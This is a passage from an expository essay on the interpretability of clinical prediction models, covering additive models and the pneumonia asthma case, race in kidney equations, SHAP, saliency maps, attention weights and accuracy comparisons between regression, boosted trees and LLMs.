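log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

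Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of values for a chosen pair, which the software can draw as a heat map. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to 46 variables from the records of 14,199 patients with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. The software first fitted a curve for each variable, then searched for pairs that helped explain what the curves had not. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, so the whole model consists of 56 graphs.

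The software built these graphs from boosted trees, which also made up the 500-tree income model that was impossible to follow. Here, though, each tree uses only one variable or one pair of variables. The trees that use only age therefore add up to a single curve, which can be read without looking at the trees.

To read the curve, a clinician finds the patient's age along the bottom and reads off its contribution to the log-odds of death. The contribution is about −0.27 up to the age of 50, reaches zero at about 70, and is +0.35 at 86. The difference between 50 and 86 is 0.62, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. To get the full effect of age, the clinician also has to add the contributions from the terms that pair age with breathing rate and with cancer.

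Some curves are easy to misread. The one for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because the data contain no heart rates in that range, so the flat section does not show that these rates are equally safe. Hospital staff had apparently treated them all as normal, and the records show them as 0, the same value used for rates that nobody measured. Caruana and colleagues therefore recommend showing how many patients each part of a curve is based on.

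Because the model only adds its terms together, a person can change one curve without changing the others. The age curve, for example, drops after 100, but very few patients were that old, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that the drop was an accident of the sample. In the slides for a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana repairs it by requiring that the curve never fall with age. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes software for making such edits by hand on the graph and seeing their effects. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), physicians used this software to correct models of pneumonia and sepsis risk. These physicians were members of the research team, so this is evidence that doctors can edit a model, but not that busy doctors elsewhere would do it well. An edit also replaces a pattern in the data with somebody's medical opinion, which can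 be wrong, as London's history of radical mastectomy shows.

### How the asthma rule came to light

The best argument for reading a model before using it is the asthma case that London discusses, which comes from a pneumonia project in the mid-1990s. Researchers at several American institutions wanted to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one of their datasets, a neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The network was a strong candidate for the clinical trial they were planning.

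Another method in the project learned if-then rules from the same kind of records. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the team took this rule to the doctors, who decided that the pattern was probably real and attributed it to the prompt hospital care these patients usually received. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

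A hospital that used the uncorrected predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the treatment that had made their predicted risk low.

This never happened, because the team decided against using the network. Nobody saw the asthma pattern inside it either. The 2015 paper says the network had "certainly" learned the pattern too, while the 2017 slides say "probably". "Probably" seems fairer, although the inference is strong, since the network learned from the same kind of data and predicted deaths more accurately. The researchers could have checked by adding asthma to some patients' records and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. But before the rule appeared, they would have had no particular reason to try asthma.

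They also knew several ways to fix the network, such as retraining it without the asthma variable, but they worried about errors they hadn't found. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received extra care, and the network might then have rated pregnancy as protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same error about asthma, but they could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

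The 2015 additive model found the asthma pattern again. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. The original project had missed the last two patterns, even though it had readable models. People still have to read such a model and question the right terms. The asthma rule was easy to catch because any doctor would find it strange, but a wrong weight that was medically plausible could have gone unnoticed.

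Caruana adds in his 2022 slides that the uncorrected model suits health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the care that hospitals actually give.

### The race coefficient in kidney equations

Researchers deliberately put race into the equations for kidney function, whereas the weight on asthma was an accident. These equations estimate how much blood the kidneys filter from the patient's age, sex and blood level of creatinine (a waste product). The widely used 2009 CKD-EPI equation also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. In the data used to develop it, Black participants had higher measured kidney function on average than other participants with the same creatinine level.

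A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so the multiplier could delay care. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their estimate falls to 20. If two patients have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the equation gives 18 for the patient who isn't Black, it gives 20.9 for the Black patient, who can't yet start building up waiting time. Critics could calculate this effect because the multiplier was published. They also argued that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever biological differences lay behind the average. In 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation without race.

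Inker, Eneanya and colleagues developed the new equation by re-estimating the other weights on data without race. When they only removed the multiplier, the old equation underestimated kidney function in Black participants by a median of 7.1 units. Re-estimating the weights reduced the underestimate to 3.6 units but produced an overestimate of 3.9 units in everyone else. The old equation with its multiplier had overestimated by 3.7 units in Black participants and by only 0.5 in others. The change therefore lost some accuracy. People can reasonably disagree about whether the loss was justified, but they know how large it was. An LLM has no printed multiplier that people could check to see whether its advice depends on a patient's race.

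### Limits of reading the terms

The terms of an additive model describe the model exactly, but they can mislead readers about the patient, partly because variables overlap. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the four largest contributions came from counts of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the last year, 10 in the last six months and 4 in the last three. The latest 4 stays are included in all four counts. The contributions add up to 1.11, and it's reasonable to conclude that frequent stays raised the prediction. The split between the four is much less informative, since a model with only one of these counts might have predicted nearly as well and assigned most of the combined contribution to that count.

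Overlap also makes editing less reliable. Setting the asthma weight to zero doesn't change the weight on chronic lung disease, so the predicted risk for a patient with both conditions would still be too low. Retraining without asthma might be worse, because variables that tend to accompany it, such as wheezing, could take over part of its effect.

A weight also doesn't show that a feature causes the outcome. A second patient in the same study also had a 93% risk of readmission, mainly because of six drugs, including the steroid prednisone and several used in chemotherapy. Together the drugs added 1.54 to the patient's score, which multiplies the odds of readmission by more than four. Stopping them to lower that risk score would be a serious mistake, because they were a sign of a cancer that was probably responding badly to treatment. Caruana and colleagues say that the model only finds associations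 and that experts must work out the causes, which they can't always do. For example, the pneumonia model has a small jump in risk at age 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, or might mean nothing.

Large models are also hard to check in full. The readmission model has 4,456 terms, and no clinician will study them all. Caruana and colleagues found that often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient, so sorting the terms for that patient helps a great deal, but it does not help someone check the whole model for another asthma rule. Large rule bases have the same weakness, as do diagnostic programs such as DXplain, which links thousands of findings to thousands of diseases. In MYCIN, a single rule was easy to check, but its effect could depend on many others. Clancey found that some rules existed mainly to control when others would run, and nobody could see this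 from the rules themselves.

Finally, a formula can be read only if its owner publishes it. Epic sells many American hospitals electronic health record software that comes with a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The first version was a form of logistic regression. A doctor could have read it as easily as the formula above, but Epic kept the full details to itself. The regression was as opaque to the doctors who received its alerts as a neural network, so choosing an interpretable type of model, as Rudin recommends, would not have helped them.

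Hospitals therefore had to judge the model by its results. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combined three outside studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Publishing the weights would have let hospitals look for problems before they switched the model on, although it would not have made the model more accurate. For example, if a sepsis model gave points for an antibiotic order, any doctor who read the weights would see that the score partly reflected a colleague's existing suspicion of infection.

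The second version is also proprietary. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports that its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, based on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems. This is a clear improvement, but most alerts were still false alarms and performance varied between institutions. The study recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

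## Why neural networks and LLMs cannot be read in the same way

If Epic had published the weights of its first sepsis model, a doctor could have read them like those of any other regression. Publishing the weights of a neural network would help much less, because no single weight shows how much a clinical fact counts toward the prediction.

### What a weight means inside a network

In logistic regression, the weight on diabetes is added directly to the log-odds. In a neural network, the diabetes input goes first to a layer of units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and, in a common design, outputs zero if the total is negative. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first.

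Suppose a neural network's diabetes input has a weight of 0.4 to one unit in the first layer. If a patient's total at that unit stays below zero even with the 0.4 added, the weight changes nothing. For another patient it raises the unit's output, which may then push the prediction up through one unit in the next layer and down through another. Diabetes also has a separate weight for every other unit in the first layer. To learn how diabetes affects one patient's prediction, someone has to run the whole network with and without it, and the result may be different for the next patient. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) accepts that examining a diagnostic network would not help a doctor understand its reasoning, since such models often contain millions of weights. An LLM has no diabetes input, only the tokens of the word, whose effect depends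 on the text around them.

Some units have a recognisable meaning, as a unit for infection or kidney failure would, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples from ResNet50, a network that classifies images. One unit responded strongly to lipstick and to wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Someone who knew only that such a unit was active could not tell which of these the network had detected.

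The usual explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. Suppose a network has one number to store two rare diseases. It can store the first as +1 and the second as −1, and later layers can tell them apart by the sign. A patient with both diseases gets 0, the same as a patient with neither, but because both diseases are rare, hardly any patient has both. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that a tiny network trained to store five features in two numbers kept only the two most important when the features were usually present. When features were rare, such networks stored more of them than they had numbers. Features stored this way are hard to read with simple tools. For two features in one number, Shi and colleagues report that a readout with a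 single non-linear step recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, while every linear readout misses at least half of the variation in each.

Superposition may not account for every polysemantic unit. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that much of the sharing of units in language models comes from words with two meanings. A unit that is active for both discharge from hospital and discharge from a wound may simply respond to the word "discharge". That makes the unit easier to explain, but a doctor still could not tell from it which meaning had affected the answer.

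Information is also spread over many layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an analysis can correctly identify one part of the network that contributes to an answer but miss others. Disabling a part may also change little even if it normally matters, because other parts can take over. Researchers try to separate the mixed features with sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite the internal numbers as a few active units), but nobody has reduced an LLM to anything like a list of points.

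### What LLMs add

A network that predicts strokes from 40 items in a hospital record is hard to read, but it has a fixed list of inputs, so a doctor can check whether race is one of them. An LLM accepts any text, so anything in the notes could affect its advice, including the order of the diagnoses or a colleague's wording. Its output is also text, and one paragraph may contain a recommendation, three reasons and a warning.

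Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images, using 26,850 questions about chest X-rays and 92,856 rewordings of them, with random sampling switched off. On X-rays from a Boston hospital, rewording changed yes-or-no answers at a rate of 3.3% for a specially trained version of Google's MedGemma-4B, 6.7% for MedGemma-4B itself and 36.8% for a model called RadFM. The paper defines this rate in one place as the share of questions with at least one changed answer and in another as a share of the rewordings, so the exact figures are hard to interpret, but the differences between models are large under either definition.

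Replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung" changed 6% to 8% of answers. Changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" changed 25% to 35%. An LLM had judged that each rewording kept the meaning, but a radiologist looking at a faint shadow could reasonably give different answers to the second pair, so some of these changes may not be errors. Most of the models were also small and open. The general-purpose ones, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, changed 19.3% and 22.8% of their answers, but the researchers tested them only on 500 questions chosen because models often changed their answers to them. Both models are weaker than the best systems of December 2026.

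A model that gives consistent answers isn't necessarily better. MedGemma-27B changed its answers less often than MedGemma-4B on questions about whether a finding was present. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-ray with a blank grey image, MedGemma-27B gave the same answer as before 85% of the time, compared with 66% for MedGemma-4B, so some of the larger model's consistency probably came from ignoring the image.

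Phrasing can't affect the stroke score, so a list of the patient's points explains it completely. An LLM's answer may depend partly on how the doctor phrased the question, which a list of clinical facts would leave out.

Random sampling causes a similar difficulty. When an LLM reverses its advice between identical runs, as some did in the bleeding-ulcer case, no fact about the patient explains the difference. Developers can make the software always pick the most probable token. But if "restart" had a probability of 55% and "wait" 45%, the LLM would then advise restarting every time. The advice would look more certain than it is, because a small change in the notes might reverse it.

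Explanations of LLMs can also go out of date, because what a hospital learned about last year's version may not hold for its replacement. Mesinovic and colleagues warn that version changes and further training also make LLMs harder to regulate. When the European guidelines dropped the point for female sex, by contrast, every cardiologist could read about the change and work out whom it affected. A hospital usually can't look inside either the old or the new version of a commercial LLM. Barez and colleagues note that research on a model's internal workings requires access to its activations (the numbers it computes along the way), which users of closed systems often lack.

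### LIME and SHAP

Because people can't read these models directly, they usually rely on post-hoc explanations. LIME, one of the best-known methods, explains a single prediction at a time. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) applied it to UmlsBERT, a small language model they had trained to predict from admission notes whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. LIME makes many copies of one patient's note with some of the words missing, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model to the results to estimate how much each word moved the prediction, and highlights the words that moved it most. Clinicians in the study liked seeing "intubated" and "unresponsive" highlighted.

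SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payment among players who earned it together. Here the players are the patient's findings and the payment is the prediction. Let v(S) be the average output of the model when the findings in the set S have this patient's values and the others vary as they do across patients. With n findings, the share of finding i is

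φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out finding i. In words, someone reveals the patient's findings one at a time and notes how much the average output changes when finding i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. The shares always add up to the difference between this patient's output and the average output.

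With 40 inputs there are about a trillion sets, so SHAP software takes samples or uses shortcuts that suit particular kinds of model. If the software combines values freely when sampling, it may run the model on patients who could not exist, such as a newborn with 30 years of diabetes. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) report in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that people can exploit this weakness to make SHAP produce misleading explanations, and they relay advice to keep unrealistic cases out of the calculation.

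### Two models with the same attribution

Even an exact Shapley value can leave out what a doctor most needs to know. Suppose two programs score patients for a meningitis alert from two yes-or-no findings, fever (a) and a stiff neck (b). Each finding is present in half of the patients, independently of the other. The first program outputs 1 if both findings are present and 0 otherwise. The second outputs the sum −0.5 + 0.75a + 0.75b. Both output 1 for a patient with both findings, and both average 0.25 across all patients.

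| | Rule: both present | Sum: −0.5 + 0.75a + 0.75b |
|---|---|---|
| Average output with neither finding revealed | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average output with only one finding revealed, as present | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Output with both present | 1 | 1 |
| Change if fever is revealed first | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Change if fever is revealed second | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| **Attribution to fever** | **0.375** | **0.375** |
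| Output with fever but no stiff neck | 0 | 0.25 |

The calculation for the stiff neck is identical, so SHAP would give each finding 0.375 under both programs. Suppose the doctor discovers that the patient's neck is stiff from an old injury and removes that finding. The rule's output drops to 0 and the sum drops to 0.25. If the alert sounds at 0.2, only the sum would still trigger it, and the doctor could not have predicted this difference from the attributions.

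The doctor might also have subtracted 0.375 from 1 and expected an output of 0.625 without the finding, which is wrong for both programs. A Shapley value compares the patient with an average over people with and without the finding, whereas the doctor wants to know the output if the finding is absent.

SHAP computed both numbers correctly, but two numbers are too few to describe how the findings work together. An extension that also gives a number to each pair of findings would distinguish the two programs, but a model with 40 inputs has 780 pairs, and groups of three or more can interact too.

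### Tests of heat maps

For images, the standard explanation is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. The simplest kind calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Other kinds modify this calculation to get a cleaner map.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until they had destroyed everything it had learned. A map that explains the network should then change a great deal. The simple map and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produced almost the same picture however much of the network the researchers randomised. Methods such as integrated gradients fell in between, with maps that changed numerically but still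 showed the recognisable outline of a bird.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels and could only guess on new images, yet some maps still highlighted sensible parts of the picture. They argue that, in medicine, an explanation that stays the same after diagnoses are assigned to CT scans at random can't explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. They also showed that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces pictures much like those of the methods that failed.

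*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) replies that some of these results may come from the test images rather than from faults in the methods. That is plausible for at least part of the evidence, since the effect was strongest for digits on a blank background, where a map has little else to highlight. But this should not reassure doctors much, because they too would be judging a map by whether it looks sensible. Passing the tests also shows only that a map depends on the model, and a map can do that while still explaining the model poorly.

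*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heat maps from seven methods with outlines drawn by radiologists. The maps came from image networks of a kind that predates LLMs. Two radiologists outlined where each of ten findings appeared, and a separate group of three did the same to show how far experts agree. A map scored a hit when its hottest point fell inside the outline. Grad-CAM, which generally did best, had significantly fewer hits than the second group of radiologists on seven of the ten findings. It did worst on findings that were small, had complicated shapes or appeared in several places. For tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the network had an AUROC of 0.969, but the map scored a hit only 36% of the time.

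Low resolution may be part of the reason. The researchers suspected that the problem came from enlarging maps of 14 by 14 pixels to fit images of about 2,000 by 2,000, according to The Decoder's *Clinical AI widespread method performs poorly in benchmark*. Each original pixel then covers a square about 140 pixels wide, too coarse for a thin tube.

But Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether the maps or the network was at fault. If the network recognised devices from something elsewhere in the image, a map that missed the device would be faithful to the network. Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines mainly tests whether the maps are plausible. The comparison still matters in practice, because doctors use the maps as if they showed where the disease is.

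### One patient or many

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations like these can help describe a model in general but are not useful for decisions about individual patients. In Cinà and colleagues' summary of the argument, users often can't tell whether the explanation of a single case is sensible, so they rely on unsupported intuition. Suppose a heat map for pneumonia highlights the lower right lung. The doctor sees a white patch there and assumes that the network responded to it. But the network may have responded to the edge of the heart, or to a wire lying across the same area, and the map would look the same.

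Cinà and colleagues accept this for images but think it applies much less to health records, because a blood glucose level has a clear meaning on its own and a pixel does not. If the explanation singles out glucose and the doctor knows that the sample was contaminated, the doctor has a good reason to distrust the prediction. This is a fair reply. Attributions are useful for noticing a wrong or irrelevant input, but less useful for working out what to do next. In the meningitis example, both inputs were meaningful, and the attributions still didn't show what would happen without one of them.

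The better reply is that developers can look for patterns in the attributions for thousands of patients and then test them, which a doctor with one patient and ten minutes can't do. In the pneumonia project, for example, attributions for the neural network would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk in patient after patient. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, published in 2025, recommends comparing the inputs with the largest shares in correct and incorrect predictions. If antibiotic orders had a large share in nearly all of a sepsis model's false alarms, its developers would know to check how the model uses them. Cinà and colleagues add that developers could discard a medically implausible model before paying for a trial or exposing patients to it.

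*Mask of Truth* used SHAP on a network that detects enlarged hearts in X-rays and found that the network relied partly on pacemakers, which can accompany heart disease but don't enlarge the heart. Some maps also highlighted spots near the edge of the image for no apparent reason. The paper warns that SHAP, which explains one image at a time, may miss a shortcut such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner. So this kind of audit can reveal a problem but can't rule one out.

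By 2026 the two sides held similar views. The survey by Barez and colleagues recommends attributions for debugging and first audits, but considers them insufficient on their own for explaining a model's internal computation. Ghassemi and colleagues had already accepted that explanations have some general use, and Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace validation. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to show explanations to clinicians.

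### From one number to a paragraph

LIME and SHAP explain a numerical output, such as the risk of death that UmlsBERT predicts. An LLM that writes a paragraph produces a new set of probabilities for every token, and each set depends on the notes and on everything the model has written so far. For a note of 600 tokens and an answer of 150, a full attribution would contain about 100,000 numbers, many of which would measure the influence of the model's own earlier words. The choice of "restart", for instance, might depend mostly on the phrase "the bleeding has stopped", which the model wrote two lines earlier, and that phrase would also need explaining.

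Deleting words also works badly on clinical notes. Removing "no" from "no sign of bleeding" gives the model the opposite fact instead of hiding the original one. The same advice can also be worded in many ways, so a drop in the probability of one exact paragraph doesn't show that the advice would have changed.

A researcher can avoid some of this by asking a narrower question, such as how each part of the notes affects the probability that the LLM answers "yes" to restarting the anticoagulant. There is then a single number to explain, but the limits of attributions described above apply again. The attributions also explain only the yes or no, not the reasons and warnings that a doctor would read. Mesinovic and colleagues make the stronger claim that heat maps and attributions fail on LLMs because the models are so complex, but they don't test it. Research on the models' internal computation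 has a similar gap. Barez and colleagues report that most tracing methods explain one token at a time, and that it is still difficult to summarise what lies behind a longer passage.

Hou and Wang's survey of 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, also included explanations written by an LLM, and 15 of the clinicians ranked these first among four kinds. UmlsBERT made the predictions, and GPT-4 then listed reasons for and against them based on the note and the predicted outcome. GPT-4 had no information about how UmlsBERT had reached its prediction, so the most popular explanations in the study had no direct connection to the model they were supposed to explain.

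### Why attention weights don't settle the matter

Attention weights are easily mistaken for an explanation of an LLM's output. The model calculates them at each layer, and they determine how much information each token takes in from the tokens before it. Even if the word "anticoagulant" draws heavily on "atrial fibrillation", the weights alone do not show that the atrial fibrillation caused the advice.

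Attention weights may not show which words determined a model's output, for several reasons. Every layer has many sets of weights, and the largest weights in each set can fall on different words. After the first layer, the numbers stored at one word also contain information from other words, so a large weight on "with" may reflect information about a cardiac arrest mentioned just before it. The weight also shows only how much the model takes from a position, and later layers may not use that information or may cancel it out.

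In Hou and Wang's study, clinicians saw highlights based on attention in UmlsBERT, and none ranked these highlights first. Several complained that words such as "of" and "with" were highlighted. Their complaints show that the highlights were implausible but not that they were unfaithful, since the model may well have gathered useful information at those words.

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention can explain a model's output. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, a review from October 2026, concludes that attention weights do not reliably explain a decision. The opposite assumption is still common. In *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging*, Babu, Nehemiah and colleagues (2026) rate the explainability of one type of image network as "good" because users can display its attention, but rate general LLMs as "very low". LLMs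 also use attention, so the ability to display it can't justify the higher rating by itself.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found a link between attention and errors. In 200 cases where radiologists had marked the abnormality, 8.4% of the model's attention fell inside the marked area when rewording changed the answer, compared with 14.2% when it didn't. Low attention to the abnormality may have made the answers unstable, or the abnormality may have been hard to see, which could explain both. Testing this would require changing what the model attends to, or covering the abnormality, and checking whether the answer changes.

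## Comparisons of accuracy: what choosing a readable model costs

Rudin denies that opaque models are generally more accurate on structured data, and London warns that a preference for simple models may harm patients. Researchers can test these claims by running several kinds of model on data from the same patients. The result depends heavily on the task. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, distinguishes conventional models, which estimate a predefined class or risk, from LLMs, which generate text and can do many kinds of work. A regression and an LLM can both use a table of test results to predict whether a patient will die in hospital, but few readable tools are built to diagnose a patient from a description of the case.

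### Regression against boosted trees

*REACT-LLM* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025) compared six conventional models with 15 LLMs on the records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital. The models had to predict seven outcomes using more than 260 facts per record, mostly from the first 24 hours in intensive care. The table gives the AUROCs of three conventional models and of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the LLM that best predicted death.

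| Outcome | Logistic regression | Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Single decision tree | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.908 | 0.909 | 0.702 | 0.870 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.733 | 0.686 | 0.532 | 0.467 |
| More than one intensive care stay | 0.756 | 0.720 | 0.562 | 0.582 |
| Sepsis | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.659 | 0.653 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.650 | 0.714 |
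| Hospital stay over 14 days | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.648 | 0.689 |
| Intensive care within 12 hours of admission | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.589 | 0.587 |

Logistic regression had the highest AUROC of all six conventional models on three outcomes. Boosted trees beat it on the other four, but only once by more than 0.02. The conventional models all ran with default settings, which may have lowered the boosted trees' AUROC, and with only about 600 patients in the test set, differences of a few hundredths could be chance. Still, these results give no sign that using regression generally reduces accuracy. However, a regression with 260 terms is much less readable than the stroke score.

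The single tree was the worst conventional model on every outcome. An untuned tree usually keeps splitting until it fits its training data almost perfectly, so this one was probably too long to read as well as inaccurate. A tree of five or six questions might have done better.

*The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) compared regression with well-tuned boosted trees on three larger datasets. It used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of patients with the outcome who are correctly flagged and the percentage without it who are correctly cleared, expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing scores 0.5. Boosting beat regression by 0.021 on hospital readmission, by 0.006 on diabetes in a telephone survey of 253,680 people, and by 0.012 on diabetic levels of blood sugar in a health survey of 10,219 people.

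The gaps are small partly because the data limit every model. If two patients have identical records and only one of them returns to hospital, no model can tell them apart. The best balanced accuracy that any model could reach is

C = ½(1 + κ), where κ = ½ Σ |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|

Here p₁(x) is the share, among patients with the outcome, whose record is x, p₀(x) is the same share among patients without it, and the sum runs over all possible records. Suppose a hospital records only whether patients live alone, which is true of 60% of those who return and 40% of those who don't. Then κ is 0.2 and the limit is 0.6. The rule "flag everyone who lives alone" reaches that limit, so no neural network, however large, could beat it.

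On readmission, Chowdhury and colleagues estimated the limit at 0.6225. Boosting reached 0.6223 and regression 0.6016. They calculated the limit from the boosted model's own probabilities, and the estimate was still rising as they added data, so the true limit may be higher. Recording more about each patient helped more than changing the model. For blood sugar, adding questionnaire answers to physical and laboratory measurements raised the estimated limit from 0.715 to 0.762, about four times what boosting added over regression.

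Choosing a readable model sometimes sacrifices more accuracy than this. In the pneumonia project of the 1990s, the neural network's AUROC was 0.09 higher than logistic regression's. Neither of the newer studies tested an additive model with curves, so we can't tell from them how much of the remaining gap a better readable model would close.

Some studies also call their models interpretable when they are not. Gao, Wolpin and colleagues (2025), in *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong*, recommend models that count a patient's past diagnoses and prescriptions, partly for their "simplicity and interpretability". The 776 counts per patient are each simple, but the models that used them were LightGBM, a form of boosted trees, and TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial datasets. The study tested no regression or point score, so the count-based models that beat an LLM were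 all opaque too.

### LLMs on the same records

In REACT-LLM, no LLM reached the AUROC of the best conventional model on any of the seven outcomes. The LLMs came closest when predicting death. On readmission, 13 of the 15 LLMs scored below 0.5, which is worse than chance. This may be because 27% of the patients died in hospital. If those patients stayed in the test data, a model that ranked the sickest patients as most likely to return would have placed many of them near the top, although they could not be readmitted. The conventional models could learn this from 6,600 past patients, whereas the LLMs relied on general medical knowledge. The comparison is therefore a fair test of asking a chatbot for a prediction, but it does not show how well an LLM could predict after training on the hospital's records. The LLMs tested date from 2025 or earlier.

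Gao and colleagues trained part of their LLM system on outcomes. A small LLM, either Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-14B, summarised each patient's record, and a separate text classifier learned to predict from the summaries. The better of the two count-based models, TabPFN and LightGBM, had a higher AUROC than the LLM system on five of eight outcomes, and on four of those five the better model was TabPFN. LightGBM alone and the LLM system each led on four outcomes, though one of LightGBM's leads was only 0.0004. The LLM system's largest lead was on lupus, at 0.837 against 0.704, but fewer than 3% of patients received that diagnosis, and the count-based model did better on a second measure that focuses on rare cases. Training may remove much of the LLMs' disadvantage, at least against boosted trees such as LightGBM.

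*Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* (Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues, 2026) included the scores that doctors already use, which neither benchmark did. It also tested a newer LLM, GPT-5.5 Thinking, in May 2026. The 216 patients, at a Turkish hospital, had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm. Such patients can lose blood supply to part of the brain in the two weeks after the bleed, and 60 of the 201 whose outcome was clear did.

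With data from the first day, the LLM had an AUROC of 0.703 for this complication. The AUROCs of the scores ranged from 0.671 for the modified Fisher scale, which grades the blood visible on a scan, to 0.716 for SEBES, which grades early brain swelling. Two intensive care specialists achieved 0.712 and 0.724. The LLM did no better than SEBES alone, although its prompt included all the scores, laboratory results, treatments and other findings.

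By the fifth day, the LLM had more data and its AUROC was 0.747, but some patients had already developed the complication. Among those who had not, its AUROC was about 0.71 however many days of data it received. The difference between the LLM and SEBES was never statistically significant. With only 60 cases, the study could have been too small to detect a modest advantage, and it excluded patients who died before the fifth day. A hospital that replaced SEBES with this LLM would still give up a readable score for little or no proven gain in accuracy.

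A study of bleeding from the stomach and nearby organs seems to favour a readable score more strongly. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models in the Clinical Management of Patients*, Rajabnia, Davoodi and colleagues (2026) tested how well the Glasgow-Blatchford score and five language models identified which of 384 patients at two Iranian hospitals were at high risk, based on their records. The score, which adds points for signs such as low blood pressure and abnormal blood tests, had an AUROC of 0.73 and, at its best cut-off, a balanced accuracy of about 0.68. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4, Grok and DeepSeek R1 gave only yes-or-no answers, with balanced accuracies of 0.54 to 0.59.

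That gap deserves little weight. The results for the score are consistent with 230 of 383 patients being at high risk, while those for the LLMs are consistent with 106 of 384, so the two sets of results may use different labels. The study also defined high risk partly by low blood pressure, a fast pulse and fainting, all of which add points to the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Its results for conventional models are even harder to interpret, because logistic regression was right for 29% of patients, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

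### When there are hardly any patients to learn from

LLMs have a clearer advantage when a hospital has data on only a few patients. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) put the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients into a prompt and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B to predict the outcomes of 400 others. They trained logistic regression, random forests, LightGBM and two neural networks designed for tables on the same few patients. The tasks were to predict death from sepsis, predict whether gastric cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, and tell two types of leukaemia apart.

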